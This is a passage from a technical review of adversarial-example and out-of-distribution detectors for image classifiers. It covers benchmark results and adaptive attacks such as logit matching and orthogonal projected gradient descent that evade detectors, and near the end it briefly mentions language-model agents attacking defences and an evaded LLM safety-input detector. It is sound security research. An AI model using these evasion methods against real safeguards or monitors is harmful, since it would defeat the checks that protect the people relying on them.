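The attack has two weaknesses. It increases the target class's total count, but the detector checks whether the counts at each layer match the usual mixture, so a neighbourhood made up entirely of the target class can also look unusual. The search also picks the smallest $\lambda$ that changes the predicted class, without requiring the image to pass the detector. A stronger attack would minimise the detector's score directly.

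Tramèr found clear evidence that the attack was too weak. On MNIST, the detector missed at most 5% of the attacked images at a false positive rate of at most 20%, even when the changes reached an L2 distance of 8.9. A change that large is equivalent to turning 79 of an image's 784 pixels from black to white, and is more than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of another class.

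An attacker with this budget can often replace an image of a 3 with a real image of an 8 from the dataset. The classifier is 99% accurate, so it will almost certainly classify the new image as an 8, and a detector that accepts at least 80% of clean images will probably accept it. An attack that changes images this much and is still detected 95% of the time therefore does worse than substituting a real image.

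The substituted image really is an 8, so no one would think the classifier had made a mistake. The budget is so large that the true label can change, and no detector can be robust to every change of this size without rejecting many ordinary digits. However, the attack used by Raghuram and colleagues penalises large changes but has no fixed limit, so 8.9 seems to describe the images it produced, not a budget they set out to defend. Tramèr treats results against particular attacks as estimates of the worst case, and readers probably will too.

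The CIFAR-10 results don't have this problem with labels, but they are also hard to believe. Subtracting the classifier's 5% error rate, a 20% false positive rate and a 19% miss rate from 100% gives a robust accuracy with detection of at least 56% at an L2 budget of 4. Tramèr proves that such a detector could be turned into a slow classifier with the same robust accuracy at half the budget. The best classifier Tramèr knew of had a robust accuracy of 10% at that smaller budget.

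### Other designs for both kinds of input

Karunanayake and colleagues use the term "unified robustness" for methods that handle both adversarial and OOD inputs. They argue that one defence takes fewer resources to run and is easier to maintain than two, and cite the computer security principle that simple mechanisms are the easiest to secure. However, an attacker who learns to control a shared score can defeat both protections at once.

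Some of the reviewed methods change how the classifier learns. PixMix, by Hendrycks and colleagues, blends training images with fractals and other complex patterns. Another method from Hendrycks and colleagues combines adversarial training, in which the network trains on adversarial examples, with the task of predicting each image's rotation. If the network can't predict an image's rotation at test time, the image is more likely to be OOD.

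Other methods leave the classifier unchanged and add a score. Kaur and colleagues train a model whose output should change predictably when its input is transformed, for example by rotation, and measure how far the actual output is from the predicted one. Osada and colleagues use a normalising flow, a reversible network that models the data distribution, and flag images that the flow reconstructs badly or that are not typical of the data. Gorbett and colleagues train a simple linear classifier on the outputs of the network's last two layers to recognise several kinds of bad input.

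| Design | AUROC on OOD images | Result on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| PixMix | 97.0% | 82.1% error under PGD, budget 2/255 |
| Adversarial training with rotations | 96.2% | 50.4% robust accuracy under PGD, budget 8/255 |
| Response to transformations | 89.5% | AUROC of 95.6% |
| Normalising flow | 96.0% | AUROC of 99.9% on PGD, 95.1% on Carlini–Wagner |
| Linear classifier on two layers | 98.6% | AUROC of 99.3% |

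All five do well on OOD images, but their adversarial results seem to differ widely. PixMix still misclassifies most attacked images and the network trained with rotations misclassifies about half, while the added scores seem close to perfect. Robust accuracy and AUROC measure different things, so we can't compare them directly. The attacks also favour the added scores. When a classifier has no separate detector, an attack on it already targets the whole defence. Karunanayake and colleagues define unified robustness using attacks on the classifier, not the detector, so a method can qualify without being tested against an attacker who tries to lower its score.

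### Two detectors from 2025

In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) propose MACS, which aims to catch adversarial images, OOD images and ordinary misclassifications with one score. This aim is close to the standard of Guérin and colleagues, who judge a detector by whether it rejects the classifier's errors.

MACS compresses the input to each chosen layer, keeping the directions that most affect the layer's output. It then sorts the compressed features into clusters and uses the labels that usually go with each cluster to estimate the class probabilities at that layer. Stacking these estimates gives a map of how the decision develops through the network. The score compares this map with the typical one for the predicted class. If the network labels an image "cat" but its early layers mostly point to "dog",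 the map will differ from the typical map for cats.

Capelli and colleagues report better results than existing methods on all three tasks, with much less computation, for two image classifiers, VGG16 and ViT-B/16. Their design doesn't obviously stop an adaptive attacker. The compression is linear and the cluster memberships vary smoothly with the features, so an attacker who knows both can compute gradients through them.

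*Unsupervised adversarial attack detection via student–teacher-based anomaly detection* (Rojas, 2025) adapts a method that factories use to find defective products. The "teacher" is the classifier. Ten small "student" networks learn to reproduce its features on clean images, each processing only a small patch at a time. The score adds the students' average error to their disagreement with each other, after putting both on the same scale. An attack has to change the teacher's features to change the label, and the students were not trained on such features, so they should fail to reproduce them. The detector uses a single set of features, whereas MACS and the detector of Raghuram and colleagues combine several layers. Rojas tested it only on adversarial images, so we don't know whether it works as a joint detector.

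The table gives the area under the ROC curve up to a false positive rate of 20%, for PGD with a budget of 8/255. A perfect detector would score 0.200, and random guessing would score 0.020.

| | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student–teacher | 0.200 | 0.185 | 0.087 | 0.023 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.200 | 0.157 | 0.167 | 0.154 |
| LID | 0.137 | 0.067 | 0.070 | 0.054 |
| Classifier accuracy under attack | 99.1% | 3.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

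The student–teacher detector is best on SVHN but barely better than guessing on ImageNet. Its perfect result on MNIST is of limited use because the classifier still labels 99.1% of those images correctly, so rejecting them mostly discards correct predictions.

Rojas then gave the attacker full knowledge of both networks. The attacker used 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 0.1 to raise the classifier's loss while lowering the detector's score, and tried 12 weightings of the two goals. An attack counted as successful if it fooled the classifier and passed a detector with a 10% false positive rate. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most attacks succeeded against every detector tested, including Mahalanobis. On SVHN, about 20% succeeded against the student–teacher detector and nearly all succeeded against the others. On MNIST, the attack failed against all of them.

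The MNIST result may partly reflect the budget of 0.1. Ordinary PGD left the MNIST classifier 95.8% accurate at a budget of 16/255 (about 0.06) and 21.6% accurate at 32/255 (about 0.13), so many of these images may have been hard to attack at 0.1 even without a detector. The 20% on SVHN is a minimum, since the attack used few steps and no random restarts. Rojas considered a longer search impractical because trying all 12 weightings already took about 100 seconds per image on one graphics card, but an attacker who needs only one image to get through could easily wait longer.

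## How ordinary novelty detectors respond to adversarial images

In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) added attacks to OpenOOD, the benchmark of Zhang and colleagues, to test how 16 OOD detectors respond to adversarial images. Most of these detectors were designed without attacks in mind. All 16 are post-hoc, meaning that engineers can add them to a trained classifier without retraining it.

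### Sixteen detectors and four attacks

The detectors belong to a few families:

- Six use only the classifier's outputs, such as the softmax confidence, the largest logit or the energy score, which sums the exponentials of all the logits.
- Four (ReAct, ASH, SCALE and DICE) clip, prune or rescale parts of the network's last layers before computing a score from the logits.
- Three measure how far an image's features are from those of the training images, using the Mahalanobis distance, its relative version or the distance to the nearest neighbours (KNN).
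- Two (ViM and NNGuide) combine features with logits.
- The last, listed as GRAM, cites a method based on the network's gradients.

The attacks were FGSM, PGD, DeepFool and masked PGD. FGSM and PGD had a perturbation budget of 8/255 on CIFAR images and 4/255 on ImageNet. Masked PGD changes only a randomly placed square of the image, but it can change that square by any amount, so the change is visible. On CIFAR-10, the square covers a sixteenth of the image.

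PGD and DeepFool fooled the classifiers almost every time. FGSM fooled the ImageNet classifier on 93% of images but the CIFAR-10 classifier on only 59%. None of the attacks tried to evade a detector, so this is the zero-knowledge setting.

### Good novelty detectors mostly miss attacks

The table gives the AUROC for seven of the detectors on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Values below 50% are worse than random guessing.

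| Detector | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, DeepFool | ImageNet, PGD | ImageNet, FGSM | ImageNet, DeepFool | ImageNet, masked PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 43.6% | 86.9% | 4.1% | 70.5% | 60.8% | 22.2% |
| Energy | 39.6% | 84.7% | 0.1% | 74.4% | 63.8% | 10.6% |
| SCALE | 34.5% | 81.7% | 0.2% | 66.3% | 57.8% | 6.9% |
| ViM | 56.8% | 84.9% | 5.2% | 71.3% | 59.9% | 24.5% |
| KNN | 69.2% | 85.8% | 55.7% | 68.4% | 58.1% | 48.4% |
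| Relative Mahalanobis | 82.7% | 85.8% | 95.2% | 73.3% | 65.1% | 51.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 84.5% | 79.6% | 99.95% | 52.9% | 49.2% | 90.0% |

Being good at detecting novel classes doesn't make a detector good at detecting adversarial images. SCALE is the newest of the 16 detectors and among the best on ordinary OOD benchmarks, yet it ranked nearly every PGD image from ImageNet as more normal than the clean ones. Twelve of the 16 had an AUROC below 6% on those PGD images. With a threshold that accepted 95% of clean images, the softmax detector accepted all the PGD images.

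Only the two Mahalanobis detectors did well against PGD on ImageNet, and neither did well against all four attacks. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance was almost perfect against PGD but no better than guessing against DeepFool. Detectors can accept many adversarial images even where their AUROC looks respectable. On CIFAR-10, at the same 95% threshold, the Mahalanobis detector accepted 48% of PGD images. The lowest acceptance rate for any detector and attack on that dataset was 39%, for KNN against DeepFool.

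FGSM again proved a weak test. On CIFAR-100, ODIN had an AUROC of 90.2% against FGSM and 17.6% against PGD.

### Why a confident error looks normal

PGD evaded the softmax threshold in Borji's test because it made the classifier confident in the wrong label. The energy score has the same weakness. The score is

$$E(x) = \log\sum_j e^{Z_j}$$

and a detector based on it rejects images whose score is too low. It will therefore accept an image with one very large logit, whichever class that logit belongs to.

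Suppose a classifier has only two classes, cat and dog. The invented logits below show how its scores for a cat photograph might change under two attacks.

| Image | Cat logit | Dog logit | Confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 8 | 3 | 99.3% | 8.0 |
| After DeepFool | 5 | 5.1 | 52.5% | 5.7 |
| After PGD | 2 | 14 | over 99.99% | 14.0 |

DeepFool stops just past the boundary between the classes, where the classifier has low confidence, so both scores fall. PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed, which can push the logit for the wrong class far above any logit the classifier produces for a clean image. The attacked image then appears more normal than the original on both scores.

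This also helps explain why DeepFool was harder to detect on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 classifier was 95% accurate and probably very confident on most clean images, so an image it was unsure about stood out. The ImageNet classifier was only 76% accurate, so it was probably unsure about many clean images too.

The energy detector's AUROC of 0.1% against PGD would become 99.9% if the defender reversed it and rejected the highest scores. But the reversed detector would tend to accept novel images and those from DeepFool, which have low scores. Rejecting scores at both ends, as the typicality test does for densities, would catch more. An attacker could get around that by stopping later than DeepFool but earlier than PGD, when the confidence and energy match those of clean images, or by choosing a suitable $\kappa$ in Carlini and Wagner's attack.

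The Mahalanobis distance may succeed against PGD for the same reason. Lorenz and colleagues attribute its success to the covariance matrix, but that doesn't explain why the detector fails against DeepFool. More likely, PGD pushes the features well past those of real members of the wrong class, while DeepFool moves them only slightly. If so, stopping PGD earlier would make the attack much harder to detect.

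### Should a detector flag a perturbed cat?

Whether these results count as failures depends on what the detector is for. Lorenz and colleagues adopt a definition under which a small perturbation doesn't change whether an image is in-distribution. Under that definition, an attacked image of a cat is still in-distribution, but their benchmark scores detectors higher for rejecting it.

One proposed way to separate attacked images from clean ones is to add a second condition, that the label must depend on different parts of the attacked image and its original. Grad-CAM measures this by using gradients to draw a heat map of the regions that most influenced the label. Almost any change to an image will alter the map a little, so the condition excludes very little. For many DeepFool images, the map hardly changed even though the label did. A defender also can't compare the two maps without the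 original image.

In *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and Liu (2022) argue that detectors should tolerate changes in appearance, because the goal of machine learning is to work beyond the training data. In their benchmarks, any image of a known class counts as in-distribution, however different it looks. For a classifier trained on MNIST digits, photographs of house numbers are in-distribution and printed letters are out-of-distribution (OOD). For a classifier trained to recognize COVID-19 in chest X-rays from one source, chest X-rays from other hospitals are in-distribution and X-rays of bones are OOD.

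Most detectors do badly by this standard. On the digit benchmark, the energy score failed to separate known from unknown classes. Zhang and colleagues found the full-spectrum setting difficult for every detector they tried. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) reports that some detectors fall to an AUROC of about 50% when the appearance of ImageNet images changes.

Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, found that recent detectors react more strongly to changed appearance than to new classes. They collected 31,807 images that closely resemble ImageNet photographs in style but show 637 new classes. When images were at a similar distance from the training images, the detectors were better at flagging familiar classes in an unfamiliar style than these new classes. In one example, zooming in on a photograph of an ostrich left its label unchanged but lowered the photograph's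 rank by nearly 40% on two detectors' scores.

To ignore appearance, Yang, Zhou and Liu propose a score called SEM. It divides the density of the last layer's features by the density of simple statistics from the first layer, which mostly describe style:

$$\mathrm{SEM}(x) = \log\frac{p(\text{features})}{p(\text{style})}$$

If content and style are independent, the style cancels, leaving only the content. SEM did much better than earlier scores on their benchmarks. But it would probably treat an attack as a change of content, because an attack can greatly alter the last layer while barely affecting the first layer's statistics.

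The full-spectrum benchmarks cover ordinary changes, such as lighting, viewpoint and blur. If we extend the same principle to attacks, a slightly perturbed image of a cat still shows a cat, so the classifier should label it correctly and the detector should accept it. By this standard, the classifier makes the error in the PGD experiments, and a detector that rejected the perturbed image would raise a false alarm.

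*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2026) objects that some changes in appearance make an image impossible to classify properly, even though its class hasn't changed. In medical imaging, for example, collecting training scans with every possible artefact is impractical, so a detector should reject scans with unfamiliar artefacts that make the prediction unreliable. This is a good reason to reject badly degraded images, but it doesn't apply to a perturbation that leaves the cat easy to recognize. Accepting attacked images is a problem in practice because the classifiers in the benchmark mislabel nearly all of them.

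### Rejecting whatever the classifier gets wrong

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, make the decision depend on the classifier. If $f(x)$ is the label it gives to an image and $y$ is the true label, the ideal detector's decision is

$$z(x) = \begin{cases} \text{accept} & \text{if } f(x) = y \\ \text{reject} & \text{if } f(x) \ne y \end{cases}$$

An image of an unknown class always gets a wrong label, so the detector should always reject it. It should accept a familiar object in an unfamiliar style only if the classifier recognizes it. It should also reject clean images that the classifier gets wrong, even though the usual definition counts them as in-distribution. This standard is close to that of Guérin and colleagues, and under it the detector should reject every successful adversarial example.

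Averly and Chao tested the idea on ImageNet classifiers using natural changes. An ordinary ResNet-50 correctly labelled 36% of artworks and other renditions of known classes, and a version trained with CLIP correctly labelled 61%. Accepting all these images would let through many errors, and rejecting them all would discard many correct labels. With its threshold set to accept 95% of ordinary images, the softmax detector accepted 72% of the renditions for the first classifier and 92% for the second, so rejecting them all was harder with the more accurate classifier.

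Softmax confidence was generally the best of the five scores tested at separating correct labels from errors, on both ordinary and changed images, but it is also among the scores that do worst against PGD. It works on ordinary errors because confidence is often low when the classifier makes them, but an attacker can search for errors where confidence is high.

Detectors can also accept misclassified images that no attacker has altered. Averly and Chao also tested ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them with high confidence. The ordinary ResNet-50 got all of them wrong, and the softmax detector accepted 81.5% of them.

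*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) points out that the definition gives researchers a clear way to grade detectors but doesn't provide a detector. A defender who could check whether $f(x) = y$ would already know the right label. The correct decision for the same image can also change when the defender replaces the classifier. That's reasonable if the aim is to prevent errors, but it means "should be rejected" no longer describes a property of the image or its source.

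### Do these scores measure novelty at all?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that output scores measure the classifier's uncertainty among the known labels and feature scores measure whether the input's features are far from those seen in training. Neither is the same as measuring whether the input comes from a different distribution. For example, a classifier trained on cats and dogs need not learn what distinguishes them from airplanes, so it may label an airplane a cat with high confidence if the airplane happens to have the features that separate cats from dogs.

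In one experiment, a ResNet-18 trained on airplanes, cats and trucks produced features for dogs that overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing. Detectors can also mistake in-distribution images for new classes. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, which makes the classifier's prediction uncertain even though the images are in-distribution. Output scores distinguished these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

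Some of the error comes from features that don't help with the task. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the principal components that best separated a particular OOD collection raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average. But the components that helped with one collection hurt detection on others, much like the layer weights in Kamoi and Kobayashi's tests. Adding an "anything else" class has the same limitation. One classifier had keyboards and porcupines as its known classes and cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It recognized bottles and cans as unknown but did poorly on hamsters and mice. Grosse and colleagues' outlier class also missed attacks unlike those in its training set.

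Estimating the density directly doesn't solve the problem. Li and colleagues give an example in which the training data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and the OOD data follow one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the training density flags points far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 85.5%. A badly wrong model, with its mean far below 0, flags larger numbers and gets about 92.1%. The perfect model does worse because it also flags very negative numbers, which the OOD source almost never produces.

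These experiments show that the scores have serious limits, but a score that measures something other than novelty can still be useful if it usually separates novel images from known ones. Larger networks also learn more of the features that distinguish new classes. With the largest network tested, a simple classifier trained on both known and novel images had an error of just over 5% on a difficult collection, though no detector trained on known images alone did as well.

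### Four inputs

Suppose a classifier has learned to recognize cats, dogs and a few other animals. The table applies the full-spectrum principle, extended to attacks, and the model-specific definition to four inputs. The last column applies Li and colleagues' objection by showing how a typical confidence score would respond to each.

| Input | Full-spectrum view | Model-specific view | Typical confidence score |
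|---|---|---|---|
| Clean cat, labelled "cat" | Accept | Accept | Usually accepts, but may reject if a dog is also in the picture |
| Perturbed cat, labelled "cat" | Accept | Accept | Accepts if the classifier is still confident |
| Perturbed cat, labelled "dog" | Accept, but the label should be "cat" | Reject | Accepts if the attack made the classifier confident |
| Unknown animal | Reject | Reject | Accepts if the animal shares the features of a known class |

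The first two views differ only on the perturbed cat labelled "dog". Averly and Chao point out that accepting every changed image is right when the classifier labels them all correctly, which makes the full-spectrum view a special case of theirs. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether to judge the detector alongside an ideal classifier or the one in use. For someone about to act on the label "dog", rejecting the image is better than accepting it, but a classifier that still labelled it "cat" would be better still.

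Both views accept the perturbed cat image that keeps its label, so a test shouldn't reward detectors for flagging every altered image. A security team may still want to know that someone tried an attack, but a two-sample test on a batch of images checks for that more directly.

It isn't always clear whether an unfamiliar animal belongs to a new class. *ImageNet-OOD* describes a classifier trained only on dogs and vehicles, which may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles. A cat is a new class by name, but it could also count as an unfamiliar example of "animal". The researchers removed such ambiguous classes from their collection, but a detector in use will encounter them.

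## The log-odds detector and attacks designed against a detector

*The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019) introduced a detector that adds random noise to the image and measures how the gaps between class scores change. Feinman and colleagues' dropout detector had randomly varied the network instead. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann reported a detection rate of 99% at a false positive rate below 1%. Within about a year, two other teams had designed attacks that cut the detection rate to almost zero.

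### How noise exposes an attack

Let $\hat c$ be the class that the classifier assigns to an image $x$. Its lead over another class $j$ is the difference between their logits, $Z_{\hat c}(x) - Z_j(x)$. This equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two softmax probabilities, hence "log-odds". The detector adds many samples of random noise $\eta$ and computes how much of the lead disappears on average:

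$$g_j(x) = \big(Z_{\hat c}(x) - Z_j(x)\big) - \mathbb{E}_\eta\big[Z_{\hat c}(x+\eta) - Z_j(x+\eta)\big]$$

Some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others. The detector therefore subtracts from each loss the average loss for clean images with the same pair of classes, then divides by the standard deviation of those clean-image losses. It rejects the image if the result exceeds a threshold for any class $j$.

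Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a dog until the logits are 12 for "cat" and 7 for "dog". On noisy copies they average 9 and 8, so the lead for "cat" falls from 5 to 1. If noise reduces this lead by an average of 0.5 for clean cat images, with a standard deviation of 0.5, a drop of 4 is seven standard deviations above average. The classifier still labels most of the noisy copies "cat", but the shift toward "dog" indicates that the image probably came from that class.

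Roth and colleagues had two reasons to expect this. Ordinary training tends to make a network stable around natural images, while an attack searches for a specific change to a single image, and they conjectured that such a change overfits. An attacked image is also far closer to its original than to any other image. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the distance to the original was about 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image in the dataset. If noise pushes the attacked image out of the wrong class, it is therefore most likely to land in the original class.

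They also ruled out the simpler explanation that attacked images are unstable only because they are very close to a decision boundary. Attacked images were farther from the nearest boundary on average (0.37) than natural ones (0.27).

On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 99.1% of PGD-attacked images for the most accurate of three networks, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. For the least accurate network, it caught 93.8% with a false positive rate of 1.4%. On five ImageNet networks, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, it caught at least 99.6% of attacked images and wrongly rejected at most 1.9% of clean ones. A further step predicted the original class from how the logits moved. This gave 92.7% accuracy under attack, compared with 55.2% for an adversarially trained network of the same design.

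Roth and colleagues tested an attacker who knew about the detector. Each PGD step used a loss averaged over 100 noisy copies of the image, so that the wrong label would survive the noise. Detection fell to 71.4%, at a false positive rate of 4.5%. They concluded that even an informed attacker couldn't evade the detector, although it missed more than a quarter of these images.

### Copying the logits of clean images

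*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) explains why averaging over noise wasn't enough. The detector measures the lead without noise minus the lead with noise, and either term can expose an attack. Images from the Carlini–Wagner attack have a small lead that noise reverses, while PGD images have a very large lead that noise can reduce by a lot. If noise cuts a PGD image's lead from 40 to 30, every noisy copy may keep its label, but the drop of 10 is still far larger than the drop of 1 for a clean image whose lead falls from 10 to 9. Averaging the attack's loss over noisy copies makes the label more stable, but it doesn't bring the lead closer to that of a clean image.

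An attacker therefore needs an image with ordinary confidence and ordinary stability. Tramèr and colleagues picked a clean image $x_t$ from another class and used PGD to minimise

$$\|Z(x') - Z(x_t)\|_2^2$$

With a budget of 8/255, this attack always fooled the classifier. The detector caught 17% of the attacked images when it used one kind of noise and 10% when it combined ten kinds. Most of the detector's earlier success against PGD had apparently come from excessive confidence. Averaging the new objective over noisy copies as well reduced detection to 0%, so the attacked images passed more often than clean ones.

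*Are Odds Really Odd?* describes a very similar attack, found independently. The attack first records the average logits of clean images in each class, with and without noise, then changes the attacked image so that its logits move towards both averages for the target class. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector caught at most 2.2% of these images at any of four noise levels. It caught 49% to 88% of images from an attack that only averaged its loss over noise.

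The paper also tried to repair the detector by training a small network on the logits of clean and attacked images. After training on the new attack, the network caught 62.7% of the images it produced, but only 1.7% once the attacker included the network in the search. Twenty-five rounds of attacking and retraining raised that to 2.9%. The paper concludes that logit statistics cannot detect adversarial examples. That conclusion is a bit too strong for an experiment with one classifier and one small detector, but there is a general reason to expect the result.

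A detector that uses only a network's logits or features can't tell a perturbed dog image from a clean cat image if those match. The classifier will also label the dog image a cat, so an attacker can fool both by matching the cat image's logits or features. If the detector also uses noisy copies of the input, the attacker has to match those too. The attack is limited only by the perturbation budget, and 8/255 was more than enough for an ordinary classifier. Tramèr and colleagues point out that matching logits is hard on adversarially trained classifiers, so their attack would probably fail there. In that case, much of the protection would come from the classifier.

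So unstable log-odds were a trait of the images that existing attacks happened to produce. The definition of an adversarial example doesn't require them, and a classifier can be accurate without them. If a detector rejects images that lack some trait of clean images, an attacker can search for misclassified images that have it.

### Combining two opposed tests

An obvious response is to demand two traits that pull against each other. Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, did this with two facts about natural images. Random noise rarely changes their predicted labels, but a deliberate attack can change them in very few steps. Their detector therefore rejects an image if noise $\eta$ changes the class probabilities $F$ too much,

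$$\|F(x) - F(x+\eta)\|_1 > \tau_1$$

or if the defender's own PGD attack on the image needs more than $\tau_2$ steps to change its label.

To keep the wrong label stable under noise, an attacker has to push the image deep into the wrong class, and a new attack then needs many steps to move it out. An image near the boundary can be moved out in a few steps, but its label is sensitive to noise. The experiments seemed to confirm that evading one test makes it harder to evade the other. In an ImageNet attack with small steps, the noise test alone caught 58.5% of images and the step count for a randomly chosen target class caught 20.5%. With steps ten times larger, the noise test caught 6.6% and the step count caught 72.4%.

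In the worst case on ImageNet, the combined detector caught 49% of attacked images while rejecting 20% of clean ones. That is unimpressive for practical use, but the attacks were allowed to change images enough to leave visible distortion, and an earlier detector caught almost none under comparable attacks.

Natural images satisfy both criteria, so the two can't be mutually exclusive, though Yu and colleagues said they were. At some distance from the boundary, an image is stable under noise and still easy to attack, and the attacker only has to find that distance.

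Tramèr and colleagues looked for it along a straight line. They first made a high-confidence adversarial image $x'$ with 100 steps of PGD, then considered the mixtures

$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x$$

They moved a mixture closer to the boundary if it was stable but too far away, and farther from the boundary if it was close but unstable. A binary search usually found a mixture that passed both tests, and if it didn't, they started again from a new $x'$. At the budgets Yu and colleagues had chosen, the attack reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector flagged none of the images.

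The original evaluation missed this partly because it added four losses, one for the classifier and three for the detector's checks. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the classifier's loss dominated. They also found that the code's version of PGD used the raw gradient instead of its sign. When a classifier is very confident, that gradient can be as small as $10^{-5}$, so a step barely moves the image. The detector counted the same kind of step, so it was partly measuring confidence instead of distance to the boundary. They think the detector would probably have worked better with standard PGD.

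### Thirteen defences with adaptive evaluations

Tramèr and colleagues re-examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, including these two detectors. Many of the others were classifiers meant to resist attacks without rejecting any inputs. Unlike the defences from 2017, nearly all had been adaptively evaluated by their designers. All thirteen were still weaker than reported, and the designers of twelve replied and confirmed the results.

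A few defences held up in part. One trains a separate detector for each class, using adversarial training, and checks each image with the detector for its assigned class. Its designers tested it with an attack that raised the highest score among the wrong-class detectors, even though only the assigned class's detector determines whether the image is accepted. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a target class, altered the image until the classifier assigned it to that class, and then raised the score of that class's detector. At a 5% false positive rate, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 30% to 11%. For a version that picks the label by comparing the detectors' scores, it fell from 55% to 37%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves alone.

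The attack's objective was flawed because it could improve without bringing the attack any closer to success. Tramèr and colleagues offer an informal rule that for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. Surviving an adaptive attack written for an earlier detector is therefore little evidence of security. They also argue that people have to design adaptive attacks by hand for each defence.

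### Conflicting gradients

Even with the right objectives, it can be hard to pursue two of them at once. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, studied the usual approach, which is to minimise a weighted sum

$$L(x') + \lambda\, g(x')$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss for the target class and $g$ is the detector's score. If $\lambda$ is too small, the image fools the classifier but gets caught. If it is too large, the image passes the detector easily but keeps its correct label. In both cases the attack has spent part of its budget on a goal it had already met. The best $\lambda$ may also change during the search, so no fixed value need work. This is why Rojas had to try 12 weightings per image.

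Their simpler remedy, selective descent, works on one goal at a time. The attack follows the classifier's gradient when the image doesn't have the target label and the detector's gradient when it does. But the two gradients often point in nearly opposite directions, so each step undoes the previous one.

Orthogonal projected gradient descent removes the conflicting part. Let $a$ be the direction that lowers the classifier's loss fastest and $b$ the direction that lowers the detector's score fastest. Instead of $a$, the attack uses

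$$a - \frac{a \cdot b}{\|b\|^2}\, b$$

which is at right angles to $b$. A small step this way makes progress on the classifier and leaves the detector's score roughly where it was. When it is the detector's turn, $a$ and $b$ swap roles.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, and let $a = (4, 1)$ and $b = (-1, 1)$. Their sum, $(3, 2)$, points slightly against $b$, so a step along it would make the image easier to detect. Since $a \cdot b = -3$ and $\|b\|^2 = 2$, the orthogonal step is $a + 1.5b = (2.5, 2.5)$. In effect, the method picks a new weight for $b$ at every step, in this case 1.5. It would have no step to take if $a$ and $b$ pointed in exactly opposite directions, but with thousands of pixels there is usually a direction that works.

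Bryniarski and colleagues tried both methods on four published detectors that nobody had broken. The table gives the share of attacks that produced a randomly chosen target label and escaped detection, with the detectors set to a 5% false positive rate and a perturbation budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255).

| Detector | What it checks | Success in original evaluation | Orthogonal | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
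| Honeypot | Features typical of decoy patterns planted during training | 2% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Dense layer analysis | Learned patterns in hidden features | at most 13% | 37.4% | 83% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency | Disagreement with a second classifier that sees a transformed image | at most 9% | 93.1% | 91.1% |
| Steganalysis | Statistics of differences between neighbouring pixels | 3% | 98.8% | not run |

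At the more common budget of 8/255, orthogonal descent succeeded every time against all four detectors. Even when the detectors rejected half of all clean images, the better of the two attacks succeeded between 62% and 98% of the time.

The steganalysis result is less direct than the others because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt that detector, replaced its final classifier with a small neural network that has usable gradients, and tested only the simpler of its two sets of pixel statistics. Neither method is always better, since selective descent did far better against dense layer analysis. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against treating the technique as a standard test for new detectors to pass.

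### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) counted more than thirty published defences that later work showed to be ineffective, and tested whether language-model agents could attack such defences on their own. Agents from early 2025 succeeded much more often against simplified teaching versions of the defences than against researchers' original code.

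Newer papers are often more open about what an informed attacker could do. *A Mimetic Detector for Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2026) presents a detector that measures how sharply pixel values change across an image, and says an attacker could bring this measure close to its clean value by accepting a lower success rate or a larger budget. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) reports that its detector of unsafe inputs to language models flagged none of the inputs from an existing adaptive attack, even though that attack ignored the detector's score. According to the paper, a good AUROC on a fixed set of inputs doesn't prevent this, because an attacker keeps changing one input until its score falls below the threshold.

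Two papers report detectors that withstood attacks designed to evade them. *SpaNN* (2025) looks for adversarial patches, which visibly change one region of an image instead of slightly changing the whole image. When its designers' attack put more weight on avoiding detection, the patches lost their effect faster than the detector lost accuracy. *Attacking the Trusted Imagination* (2026) tests a detector for world models, which predict future video frames before a system acts. The attacker could again evade detection only by no longer doing damage. But that attack minimised a weighted sum of the two goals, an approach Bryniarski and colleagues found unreliable, so a better attack might do damage and still evade detection.

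A detector can also be trained against adaptive attacks from the start, as *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) proposed. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) leave the classifier unchanged and train a copy of it as a "verifier". During training, PGD searches for images that fool the classifier and make the verifier miss the true label, and the verifier learns to predict that label correctly. In use, the system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's predicted label.

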